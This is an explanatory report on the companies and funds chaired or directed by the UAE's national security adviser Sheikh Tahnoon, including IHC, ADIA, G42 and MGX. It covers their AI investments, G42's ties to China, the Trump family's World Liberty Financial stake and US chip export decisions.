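# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed's network: Royal Group, IHC, ADIA, ADQ, G42 and MGX

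## How one official came to head both security and investment, 1996 to 2023

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, born in 1968, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a younger brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The companies he chairs include International Holding Company (IHC), the largest on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange; First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender; and Abu Dhabi's two main AI companies, the AI and cloud company G42 and the investment company MGX. He therefore meets foreign governments about security and foreign companies about investment. During a two-day stay in Washington in March 2025, he met both President Donald Trump and executives from Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and BlackRock, according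 to *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* in Gulf Business.

The companies and funds that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, owns or directs through close associates have no common parent or collective name, so this report calls them "the network" for convenience.

### State money and family money

The Al Nahyan family rules Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates. The emirate's ruler, Sheikh Mohamed, is also the UAE's president and heads the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs (the Supreme Council), which oversees Abu Dhabi's finances, investments and natural resources. Sheikh Tahnoon has sat on the Supreme Council since December 2020. The Supreme Council decides who runs the state's money, and ADIA says the council appoints its chairman, managing director and board members.

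Members of the family also own private businesses, and their money is not clearly separate from the state's. A state fund and an IHC subsidiary together own most of PureHealth, the country's biggest healthcare network. State funds and family companies also sell assets to each other in what bankers call "left pocket-right pocket" deals, according to the Financial Times in *How Abu Dhabi's economy came to be dominated by IHC* (2025). Its example was IHC's sale of a 42.5% stake in the property developer Modon to a government fund, L'imad.

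To say that Sheikh Tahnoon "controls" all this hides some large differences, and it helps to keep four kinds of power apart.

- **Owning** a company means that its assets and profits are his, or his family's, to dispose of.
- **Holding a majority of shares** gives him the votes to decide what a company does, but other shareholders have a claim on the results.
- **Chairing state money** lets him direct a fund whose assets belong to the emirate, for as long as the Supreme Council leaves him in the chair.
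- **Directing through trusted associates** means that people who have long worked for him hold the seats or the shares. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial: careers, and names that recur from board to board.

Royal Group, the ruling family's private holding company, is the clearest case of ownership; the Financial Times calls it simply Sheikh Tahnoon's company. IHC's *Corporate Governance Report* for 2024 puts the combined stake of Royal Group and a second company, PAL Group, at 61.20%. One held 48.56% and the other 12.64%, so IHC has a majority owner only if the two vote together. The majority therefore depends partly on an associate, Syed Basar Shueb, the long-time head of PAL Group. The two companies probably do vote together, since Shueb started out as a network engineer at Royal Group, according to Business Chief's *How did IHC become the Arab world's second-largest company?*,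 and has been IHC's chief executive since 2019.

G42 is harder to classify as state or private. The state investor Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake both own stakes, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*, and Microsoft bought a minority holding in 2024. MGX is closer to a state fund, since The Edge Malaysia reported when MGX launched that Abu Dhabi's government would supply its first capital. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on MGX's board, as does Jassem Al Zaabi, who is also a director of ADIA and First Abu Dhabi Bank.

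Sheikh Tahnoon's posts are better documented at some bodies than at others. First Abu Dhabi Bank's *Board of Directors* lists him as chairman and dates his seat to 31 March 2017. IHC's *Investor Relations* also lists him as chairman. He chaired ADIA's first board meeting of 2026, which Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled attended, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi leaders review Adia progress as it marks 50th year* (2026). He was appointed there by a resolution restructuring the board, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office published as *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues a resolution to restructure*. Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Sheikh Tahnoun Named as New Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority* (2023) dates the resolution to 9 March 2023 and notes that he already chaired ADQ, a state fund for domestic infrastructure and industry. He was still ADQ's chairman on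 19 December 2025, a month before its merger into L'imad (ADQ, 2025). He also chaired MGX's first board meeting, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*. For Royal Group, the first-hand evidence is older: a statement he gave Reuters as its chairman in May 2023, for *UAE’s Royal Group targets US investments* (2023). For G42, the evidence comes from IHC's biography of him.

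| Body | What it is | Who owns it | His role | Since | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Group | Private holding company | The ruling family | Chairman | Start unclear; in post by May 2023 | Reuters |
| IHC | Listed conglomerate | Royal Group and PAL Group, 61.20% together | Chairman | April 2020 | IHC |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Largest UAE lender | Shareholders of a listed company | Chairman | On the board from 31 March 2017 | First Abu Dhabi Bank |
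| ADQ | State fund, founded 2018 | Abu Dhabi's government | Chairman until January 2026 | Start unclear; in post by March 2023 | ADQ |
| ADIA | Sovereign wealth fund | The emirate | Chairman | March 2023 | Abu Dhabi Media Office |
| G42 | AI and cloud company | Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft among others | Chairman | Start unclear; in post by 2024 | IHC |
| MGX | AI investment company | Founding partners Mubadala and G42 | Chairman | 2024 | Abu Dhabi Media Office |

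### From his father's office to ADIA

Sheikh Tahnoon entered public life in 1996 as director of the private department of his father, Sheikh Zayed, the UAE's founding president. *Abu Dhabi's $275 billion secret* (Davidson 2026) treats the job as an apprenticeship in how the state works. Christopher Davidson, an academic who has written a book on IHC, gives the fullest sympathetic account of the sheikh's career. Royal Group, the sheikh's private business, started out in construction and real estate in the same decade. By 2014, before he held any of the top state offices, it had more than 60 subsidiaries and brought in over $8 billion a year, on Davidson's figures.

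Sheikh Tahnoon rose in security under another brother, Sheikh Hazza bin Zayed, who had been national security adviser since 2006. He was Sheikh Hazza's deputy by 2013, and in February 2016 Sheikh Khalifa, then president, gave him the post. According to Davidson, he interprets the job broadly, to cover food supply, energy independence and control over technology as well as armies. That interpretation gives a national security adviser official reasons to care about farms, power stations and data centres, which Sheikh Tahnoon's companies also buy.

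The financial posts followed quickly. He has been on the board of First Abu Dhabi Bank since a merger created it in 2017, and Zonebourse's *Tahnoun Al-Nahyan* lists him as a past chairman of First Gulf Bank, one of the two banks that merged. First Abu Dhabi Bank doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of power because it is a listed company rather than a state fund, but he is again a chairman rather than an owner. Abu Dhabi set up ADQ in 2018. Under his chairmanship, its portfolio included the airline Etihad, the emirate's airports and ports, the power and water company TAQA, and food and healthcare businesses. This portfolio closely matches what the broad reading of national security would cover. He became chairman of IHC in April 2020 and joined the Supreme Council eight months later.

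Sheikh Tahnoon's appointment as chairman of ADIA in March 2023 was a bigger promotion than his earlier ones. At the end of 2021, according to ADIA, the fund's chairman was the ruler, Sheikh Khalifa, and his deputy was the future ruler, Sheikh Mohamed. Sheikh Tahnoon was neither ruler nor crown prince when he became chairman. Later that month he became one of Abu Dhabi's two deputy rulers, alongside Sheikh Hazza. In NDTV's *The Sheikh Who Dominates One Of The World's Hottest Stock Markets* (2024), Steffen Hertog, who studies the Gulf at the London School of Economics, called it "unusual even by Gulf standards" for someone in that position to have so much control.

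As chair, Sheikh Tahnoon can steer ADIA but does not control it directly. Gulf Business writes of his "direct control" over the assets of all the bodies he heads, which is too strong for ADIA. Its board sets strategy and decides how much risk the fund should take for how much return. The managing director, another brother, Sheikh Hamed, carries out the strategy and is responsible for the investing. The 2023 resolution named seven directors, four of them Al Nahyans, including Sheikh Khaled, the ruler's son. Sheikh Tahnoon faces two constraints at ADIA that have no equivalent at Royal Group: he works in front of relatives who have their own standing with the ruler, and the council that appointed him can replace him.

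### How a fish farm became the largest company on the exchange

IHC began as Asmak, a fish-farming company that grew out of a UAE arms deal. The UAE required foreign arms suppliers to invest the equivalent of 60% of their contracts' value in other parts of its economy. When it bought Mirage jets from the French manufacturer Dassault in 1998, some of the money Dassault had to invest went into starting Asmak. IHC's *History* dates the founding to that year and the stock exchange listing to 2005.

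Asmak stopped farming fish in the UAE and Oman in 2009 because of red tides, blooms of algae that use up the oxygen in the water, and turned to buying fish abroad for supermarkets and caterers. By the end of 2010 it was losing money. Its largest shareholder, with 47%, was Hydra Properties, a developer that Royal Group owned outright. Royal Group then agreed to put in 420 million dirhams (about $114 million) through two-year convertible bonds, loans that the lender can turn into shares, as The National reported in *Fish-farming company nets Dh420m backing for expansion*. Asmak said it would use the money to buy companies in other sectors. Royal Group therefore had a small listed company that could expand beyond fish, years before anybody outside Abu Dhabi took notice.

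Davidson dates the consolidation of Royal Group's businesses into IHC from 2014 onwards, but the accounts suggest that most of it happened after Shueb became chief executive in July 2019. Shueb told the Financial Times that Royal Group had transferred more than 40 companies to IHC, most of them for one dirham each (about 27 US cents), although IHC valued the companies at $4.7 billion in total (*The UAE business that went from obscurity to a $240bn valuation in 3 years*, 2023).

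If Royal Group transfers a poultry business to IHC for one dirham, for example, IHC adds the business's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. Because IHC has paid almost nothing, the difference between the assets and debts goes straight into its equity, the part of the balance sheet that belongs to shareholders. Accountants call this a combination of entities under common control. The same party controls both companies before and after the transfer, so no independent buyer or seller has tested the price. IHC's report for 2019 records the brokerage Shuaa Securities as a commercial purchase, but Al Ajban Poultry and the cinema company Cine Royal as combinations under common control. According to IHC, such combinations added 1.72 billion dirhams to its equity in the first nine months of 2020, about as much as its shareholders gained from the group's earnings in the same period.

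Royal Group gave up little in the transfers. It exchanged full ownership of the companies for a majority stake in a larger one, and IHC's outside shareholders received a share of the transferred businesses for almost nothing. Royal Group gained a stock market price for businesses that had none before.

IHC's share price rose by about 42,000% in four years. It went from 0.96 dirhams in January 2019 to 410 dirhams, according to Asia Business Daily's *UAE Fish Farm Operator IHC, Whose Stock Price Soared 400 Times, Emerges as a Global Player*. Total assets grew from roughly $200 million in 2019 to $72 billion in 2023. They grew fastest in 2021, when they rose from 14.0 billion to 89.0 billion dirhams, according to IHC's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

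The one-dirham transfers cannot directly account for most of that, because the companies were worth $4.7 billion, less than a tenth of the $54 billion in assets that the Financial Times reported in January 2023. IHC also bought companies, booked gains on investments and took in further parts of the sheikh's holdings. In January 2024 it announced that it would absorb 2PointZero, a new firm with $27 billion of assets that included mining and financial businesses from his portfolio, as Bloomberg reported in *Abu Dhabi Royal Sets Up New Firm to Hold $27 Billion in Assets* (2024).

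Consolidation also inflates the total, because a parent company records all of a subsidiary's assets as its own, even if it owns only 51% of the shares. The split of profits gives an idea of the size of the effect. IHC's *Audited Financial Statements* show that the group earned 25.7 billion dirhams in 2024, of which only 15.8 billion belonged to IHC's own shareholders and the rest to outside owners of its subsidiaries. Assets have kept growing, reaching 428.6 billion dirhams (about $117 billion) at the end of 2025, according to IHC's *2025 Annual Report*, but the share price stopped rising long ago.

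In December 2025, IHC made up 41.5% of the FTSE ADX General Index, the Abu Dhabi exchange's benchmark, not counting its listed subsidiaries. First Abu Dhabi Bank came second with 10%. NDTV calculated that all the companies Sheikh Tahnoon owned or oversaw had a combined weight of at least 65% in March 2024. IHC also owned the exchange's most active broker, and ADQ, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chaired, oversaw the exchange.

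### Shared information and thin trading

Davidson thinks that this concentration is the reason for the success. A ruler's brother can plan over decades without worrying about the next quarter's results, and he can change course fast: G42 dropped its Chinese partners for American ones within months. Paying one dirham for a company also left IHC with its cash free for other purchases. But the advantage that Davidson puts first is information. Because one man oversees the security services, the state's funds and the largest listed company, he writes, risk assessments, diplomatic intelligence and market knowledge all reach a single point of decision. He calls this the "intelligence premium". (He also counts G42 as part of IHC, whereas IHC lists it among its chairman's outside posts.)

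Davidson's account of how the network works is plausible, but it doesn't explain IHC's returns well. Davidson names no investment that intelligence made possible, and a company that receives dozens of businesses for a dirham each will show extraordinary growth whatever its chairman knows. The argument also supports most of what critics allege. If what the national security adviser learns in office helps IHC invest, its competitors and the people who sell to it are dealing with someone who has read the state's files. Davidson acknowledges the worry about conflicts of interest and says that critics and admirers "both have a point".

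Hertog told NDTV that coordination between state investors and government departments can bring real economic advantages, but that private competitors may not be competing on equal terms and minority shareholders may not have enough protection. Some private company executives in Abu Dhabi told the Financial Times that competition is rigged against them. Shueb denies this, and told the paper that IHC gets "zero preference" in public tenders and earns 54% of its revenue abroad.

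The share price is a poor guide to who is right, because so few shares change hands. UAE nationals and companies hold about 90% of IHC, and private individuals of every nationality held 0.77% at the end of 2024. During that year the price stayed between 399.5 and 416 dirhams, and in April its high and low were only 0.1 dirhams apart. At the year's closing price, IHC's market value was about 888 billion dirhams, more than three and a half times the equity in its accounts. That may be a fair price for a company with its connections, but hardly anyone outside the company checks it. The Financial Times found no independent bank research on IHC and no credit rating, and bankers privately told the paper that they doubted the valuations of IHC's holdings. Even Davidson told the paper that IHC's dominance of the market puts off many outside investors.

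IHC's board has given the chairman and vice-chairman a power of attorney to sign for the company, its subsidiaries and its affiliates in all matters. In its governance report for 2024, IHC classed the chairman as an independent director. A three-member audit committee is responsible for checking deals with related companies, including Royal Group, for conflicts of interest. Its chairwoman has spent 19 years at Royal Group, and the other two members are the chairman of an IHC subsidiary and an official of the Ministry of Presidential Affairs. IHC also classes all three as independent.

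## G42's break with Chinese partners and MGX's stakes in American AI companies

The weak checks at IHC are mainly a problem for its minority shareholders. G42's conduct also concerns the American government, because the company depends on chips and software that Washington restricts and spent several years working closely with Chinese companies American officials distrust.

### G42's Chinese partners

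G42, founded in 2018, builds AI systems and runs data centres, and its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supplied some of G42's equipment. In 2020 G42 opened a Covid-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, and ran the UAE trial of a vaccine from the Chinese state-owned company Sinopharm. Its investment fund later bought shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 did much of this openly and publicised the pandemic work.

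American officials worried about what might pass through these connections. On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, asking her to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply controlled technology to foreign companies on the list, so a listing could have cut G42 off from the most advanced chips.

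Gallagher's evidence was uneven, judging by the summary published with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). The links to Huawei and BGI were real business relationships. Gallagher cited documents the committee had reviewed for his most serious charge, that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, ran or was affiliated with a network of companies in the UAE and China that materially supported China's military and human rights abuses. His other points were about risks. Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI did business with G42, which in the committee's view exposed them to theft of their technology. Companies and executives linked to G42 also had ties to a Chinese scientist whom the committee accused of stealing American research, and Gallagher feared that he might steal more for G42. The summary contains no case of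 G42 itself handing American technology to China.

G42 categorically denied the allegations. It said its strategy was to align fully with its American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies" in advanced technologies, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024) quotes Gallagher as having written that G42 "maintains active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Gallagher meant old relationships that G42 was winding down, or ones outside what G42 counted as advanced technology.

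It is plausible that G42 was already winding down its Chinese ties. In December 2023, a month before the letter, Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. So the letter didn't start the break, though it made delay riskier. By 10 February 2024, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher welcomed the news and added that "there is no such thing as a private company in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

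A sale like this ends the tie only if the buyer is outside the network. If another company in the network buys the shares, they leave G42's accounts, but its chairman has the same exposure to China as before. Replacing Huawei equipment is easier to verify, since an inspector can look at what is in a data centre.

### What Microsoft got, and who could enforce it

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, which went to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. By giving up its Chinese partners, G42 gained a large American investor and a better chance of getting American chips.

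Microsoft had therefore taken on some of the policing that governments usually do. Smith told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 if it broke its commitments, and could enforce them through arbitration in London. That spares Microsoft from having to sue the national security adviser's company in UAE courts. But Microsoft had just invested $1.5 billion in G42 and hoped to sell more cloud services in the region, so punishing a breach would damage its own investment.

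The US government kept a stronger means of control, the export licence, which permits the shipment of a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. It could refuse to license exports of advanced chips to the UAE, whatever Microsoft and G42 had agreed. Refusal is much less effective once the chips have been delivered, and neither arbitration in London nor export licensing can recover an AI model that has been copied.

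### The people around MGX's table

The Microsoft deal brought American money into G42. MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched the same year, sends Abu Dhabi's money the other way.

MGX's founding partners, Mubadala and G42, are well represented on its board. Sheikh Tahnoon, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman attended the board's third meeting of 2026, on 19 October, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). All five have a background in a state fund or at G42. Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, Al Zaabi also sits on ADIA's board, and Edelman is an American lawyer who has served as G42's general counsel. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala.

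MGX and G42 deal with some of the same American companies in different roles. MGX invests in OpenAI, which Gallagher's committee had listed among the companies doing business with G42. When Peng Xiao reviews OpenAI's revenue as an MGX director, he also learns about the finances of a company that G42 negotiates with.

### What MGX bought

MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three rival developers of the most advanced AI models. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (June 2026) concluded that these stakes gave the UAE more exposure to the AI race through private markets than any other Gulf state had.

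At an MGX board meeting in September 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon "reviewed and endorsed" a further investment in OpenAI and one in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, according to Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had made five follow-on investments in OpenAI by late 2026. MGX also invested in Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026. Anthropic's announcement lists four firms as leading the round, six as co-leading it, and MGX among 18 other "significant investors" (Anthropic, 2026).

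| Company | Financing | Company's valuation | MGX's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 round | $300 billion | Took part | Khan |
| OpenAI | $122 billion round | Not given | Co-led | Varghese |
| xAI | $20 billion round | Not given | Took part | Varghese |
| Databricks | $1 billion Series K, 2025 | Not given | Co-led | Khan |
| Databricks | $5 billion round, 2026 | $190 billion | Took part | Al Bayan |
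| SpaceX | Public offering of about $85.7 billion, 2026 | Not given | Shareholder | Al Bayan |
| Anthropic | $30 billion Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | Co-led | Varghese |
| Anthropic | $65 billion Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | Took part | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Public offering, November 2026 | Up to $1.4 trillion sought | Bought more shares | Varghese |

The table lists the full size of each funding round, and MGX supplied only part of each. The SpaceX and xAI rows overlap because SpaceX is now xAI's parent company, and some of MGX's SpaceX holding may have begun as xAI shares.

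A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others accept them, but the title means less in very large rounds. Anthropic credited MGX as one of several firms that led its Series G alongside Singapore's state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, according to Combs (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. Two days before that announcement, MGX was in talks to contribute "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Even $900 million would have been 3% of the $30 billion round.

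### The size of the Anthropic stake

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price. That would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026).

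MGX's gain is too large to have come only from the investments reported in February. Anthropic's value had risen a little more than fourfold since the Series G, so $900 million invested then would have gained about $3 billion. Coatue, another Anthropic investor, had put in $4.75 billion over several rounds and held a stake worth about $10.5 billion just before the listing, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* (2026). MGX's gain is more than three times Coatue's.

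Either MGX invested far more than Bloomberg's sources expected, or it already owned cheap shares. Accounts disagree on whether it held a stake before the Series G. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* described Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as the only known Middle Eastern backer before that round, while Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake. Varghese's version fits the numbers better. A Mubadala subsidiary bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in March 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value. If those shares passed to MGX, they could explain much of the gain.

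A $20 billion gain means MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion, which is over 1% of the company. The stake is almost certainly below 5%, the level above which American rules require a prospectus to name a holder of voting shares. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking, 5% would have been worth about $70 billion, far more than MGX's whole $49 billion first fund.

### The argument over Gulf money

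Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for taking investment from Gulf states in a message to staff on 20 July 2025, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that the Middle East had easily $100 billion or more of capital and that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder", as quoted by Oladimeji (2025) in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. Amodei accepted the main objection, that the investment would enrich "dictators", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

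This was awkward for Amodei, who had previously argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. WIRED reported that he still opposed large AI training centres in the Gulf, because they would put part of the AI supply chain in authoritarian hands, but thought a purely financial stake was acceptable. He recognised that an investor that might contribute to the next round has some soft power over the company even without a formal say, and he expected that the largest sums might come with requests. His solution was to accept only money that came without conditions.

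MGX alone has gained about $20 billion on paper, so the enrichment is no longer hypothetical. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed the money. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it is difficult to argue that a contribution of MGX's size was keeping it at the frontier. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Amodei was also writing 15 months earlier, when he could not have known how eager other investors would be. His argument was reasonable for a company unsure of its next funding round, but it has become weaker as Anthropic has grown richer.

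### Passive money and a security chief

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company whose ordinary shareholders cannot take formal control. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. MGX's shares from the public offering are Class A, with one vote each, so at least some of its holding carries votes, but it shares the remaining 49.9% with every other owner of voting stock. A shareholder with 1% or 2% cannot change Anthropic's policy by voting. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

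MGX isn't always this passive. It joined Silver Lake in buying 51% of the chipmaker Altera in a deal that valued the company at $8.7 billion, and it and its partners own Aligned Data Centers outright. Khan reported that in September 2025 MGX was also in talks to invest in TikTok's American business and receive a board seat. So MGX is passive in Anthropic because of the terms Anthropic offered.

Influence without votes is harder to rule out. Investors in private companies commonly get regular financial reports, the right to buy shares in later rounds to keep their percentage from shrinking, and a vote on changes that would hurt their class of shares. Large investors also get time with senior executives. For a pension fund, these rights protect its money. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, can also use the information as national security adviser and as chairman of G42, which buys American technology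 and competes for data-centre business. Financial reports rarely contain technical secrets, but they can show how much computing power a company needs and when it will next need money, which is useful in a negotiation. It is not known whether Sheikh Tahnoon has used MGX's information in this way.

Gallagher thought a Chinese company's formal independence mattered little if the state could direct it, and MGX raises a similar concern. Abu Dhabi is an American partner, and nobody has shown that MGX uses its stakes for intelligence. But Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, so its board doesn't need instructions to know what the state wants. MGX's contracts are those of a purely financial investor, but they are weak evidence of its motives.

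A practical way for a company to limit an investor's influence is to need its money less. MGX's soft power over Anthropic depends on Anthropic wanting more of its money, and with $131 billion in hand, Anthropic can refuse its requests. The public listing also helps, because Anthropic must now publish its results to everyone at once and can raise money from anyone who buys its shares. OpenAI is more exposed because MGX co-led its $122 billion round and, with its listing put off until 2027, it still depends on private investors for new money.

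## The World Liberty Financial stake and the 2025 chip agreement

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Over the next ten months, the Trump administration dropped a planned cap on AI chip exports, agreed to a framework that could send the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and allowed G42 to buy its first large batch. World Liberty and the White House deny that the investment and the chip decisions were connected.

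### Who sold, who signed and where the money went

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty in autumn 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a property developer and old friend of Trump's, and Witkoff's sons. In November Trump picked Witkoff as his Middle East envoy. Witkoff then went to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Sheikh Tahnoon, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee. About a week after the trip, two companies named Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

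Aryam's payment of $500 million for 49% of World Liberty valued the company at about $1.02 billion. Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that at its launch the company had no products except a token called WLFI, which it sold to investors for $550 million. Aryam's shares carry no rights to that token, according to Ledger Insights' *Trump linked crypto venture World Liberty sold 49% stake to UAE state*. Aryam was therefore paying for whatever the company might build later and for its founders' name. Few start-ups without a working product are valued at a billion dollars.

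Of the first $250 million instalment, about $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). EnterpriseAM reports that companies linked to World Liberty's founders received everything that didn't go to the Trumps.

The Trump family owned 75% of World Liberty before the sale, on Ledger Insights' figures, and $187 million is almost exactly 75% of the $250 million first instalment. The existing owners therefore probably each sold part of their own holdings, in which case the company kept none of that instalment. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, has defended the deal as something any private company might do "when raising capital", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake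 to UAE investment firm*. But a sale of the owners' own holdings raises no capital for the company. Some of the second $250 million may have gone to the company, but the published accounts don't trace it.

Eric Trump signed for the sellers. Two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants, who both hold top positions at G42, signed for Aryam, according to Weiss, who doesn't name them. The deal gave Aryam two seats on World Liberty's board. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman of G42 joined the board after the investment, and a third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's "chief strategic advisor" while keeping his job at G42. Aryam and G42 are separate companies, but Sheikh Tahnoon acted through the same few associates at both. Xiao, who ran G42, and Edelman, who handled its legal affairs, were therefore helping to oversee a Trump family business while G42 sought chips from the Trump administration.

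### The $2 billion that passed through USD1

In March 2025 World Liberty launched USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to keep a fixed value of one dollar. The same month, MGX announced that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May World Liberty revealed that MGX was paying in USD1.

MGX used the $2 billion to buy shares in Binance, so critics are wrong when they describe it as a payment to the Trumps. In a transaction of this kind, the buyer gives dollars to the issuer, which creates the same number of tokens, and the buyer then exchanges the tokens for the seller's shares. The issuer has to keep the dollars in reserve in case the holder redeems the tokens, but it can invest them in safe assets such as short-term government debt and keep the interest. MGX paid no more than it would have paid in cash, and World Liberty gained a reserve that earned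 money for as long as nobody redeemed the tokens.

At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. About $30 million of that would go to the Trump family, according to a Bloomberg calculation that Senate Banking Democrats cite. That figure is consistent with the Aryam deal. If a family owns 75% of a company and each owner sells 49% of its stake, the family keeps about 38% of the company, and 38% of $80 million is $30.4 million. If Aryam's shares carry an equal claim on the interest, Aryam would receive about $39 million a year. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and backs Aryam, so much of the benefit from MGX's choice of currency may have gone back to his own side.

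The transaction mattered a great deal to USD1. It took the value of the tokens in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, so one customer accounted for over nine-tenths of them. (Senate Banking Democrats call this figure World Liberty's market capitalisation, but it measures tokens that the company must be ready to redeem, and says little about what the company is worth.)

Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose USD1 and that Binance gave World Liberty no special treatment, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). But World Liberty's income also depended on Binance keeping the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025. Binance had its own reasons to please President Trump. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against the exchange on 29 May 2025, and in October Trump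 pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering.

### From a cap to 500,000 chips a year

Three days before Aryam signed, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which governed exports of AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy without limit, countries of concern could buy nothing, and everyone else, including the UAE, faced a cap. G42's earlier ties to China made American officials fear that China would get access to Emirati data centres.

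On his visit to Washington in March 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon told Trump that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. On 31 March the Treasury-led committee that reviews foreign investments cleared G42's stake in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips. On 8 May the Treasury announced a faster review for investors it already knows, a change the UAE had lobbied for.

The Commerce Department rescinded the diffusion rule on 13 May, two days before its compliance deadline. The UAE still needed export licences, but there was no longer a ceiling on how many chips they could cover. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, the two governments agreed on a preliminary framework under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for five years, or up to 2.5 million in total. G42 would get a fifth, or 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centres in the UAE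 would get most of the rest.

The chips were meant largely for a new five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first big project there was to be Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would run, with Nvidia supplying the chips. The companies announced it on 22 May 2025. The US government's decision on the chips would therefore also affect the business of some of the largest American technology companies.

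The framework alone did not give G42 any chips. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the campus deal was far from final, and the Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy chips until 19 November. It approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about a third of the number planned for G42 in a single year under the framework. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), five Democratic senators valued the order at over a billion dollars.

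### When the public found out

The chip decisions were public from the start. The sale of the World Liberty stake stayed secret for just over a year.

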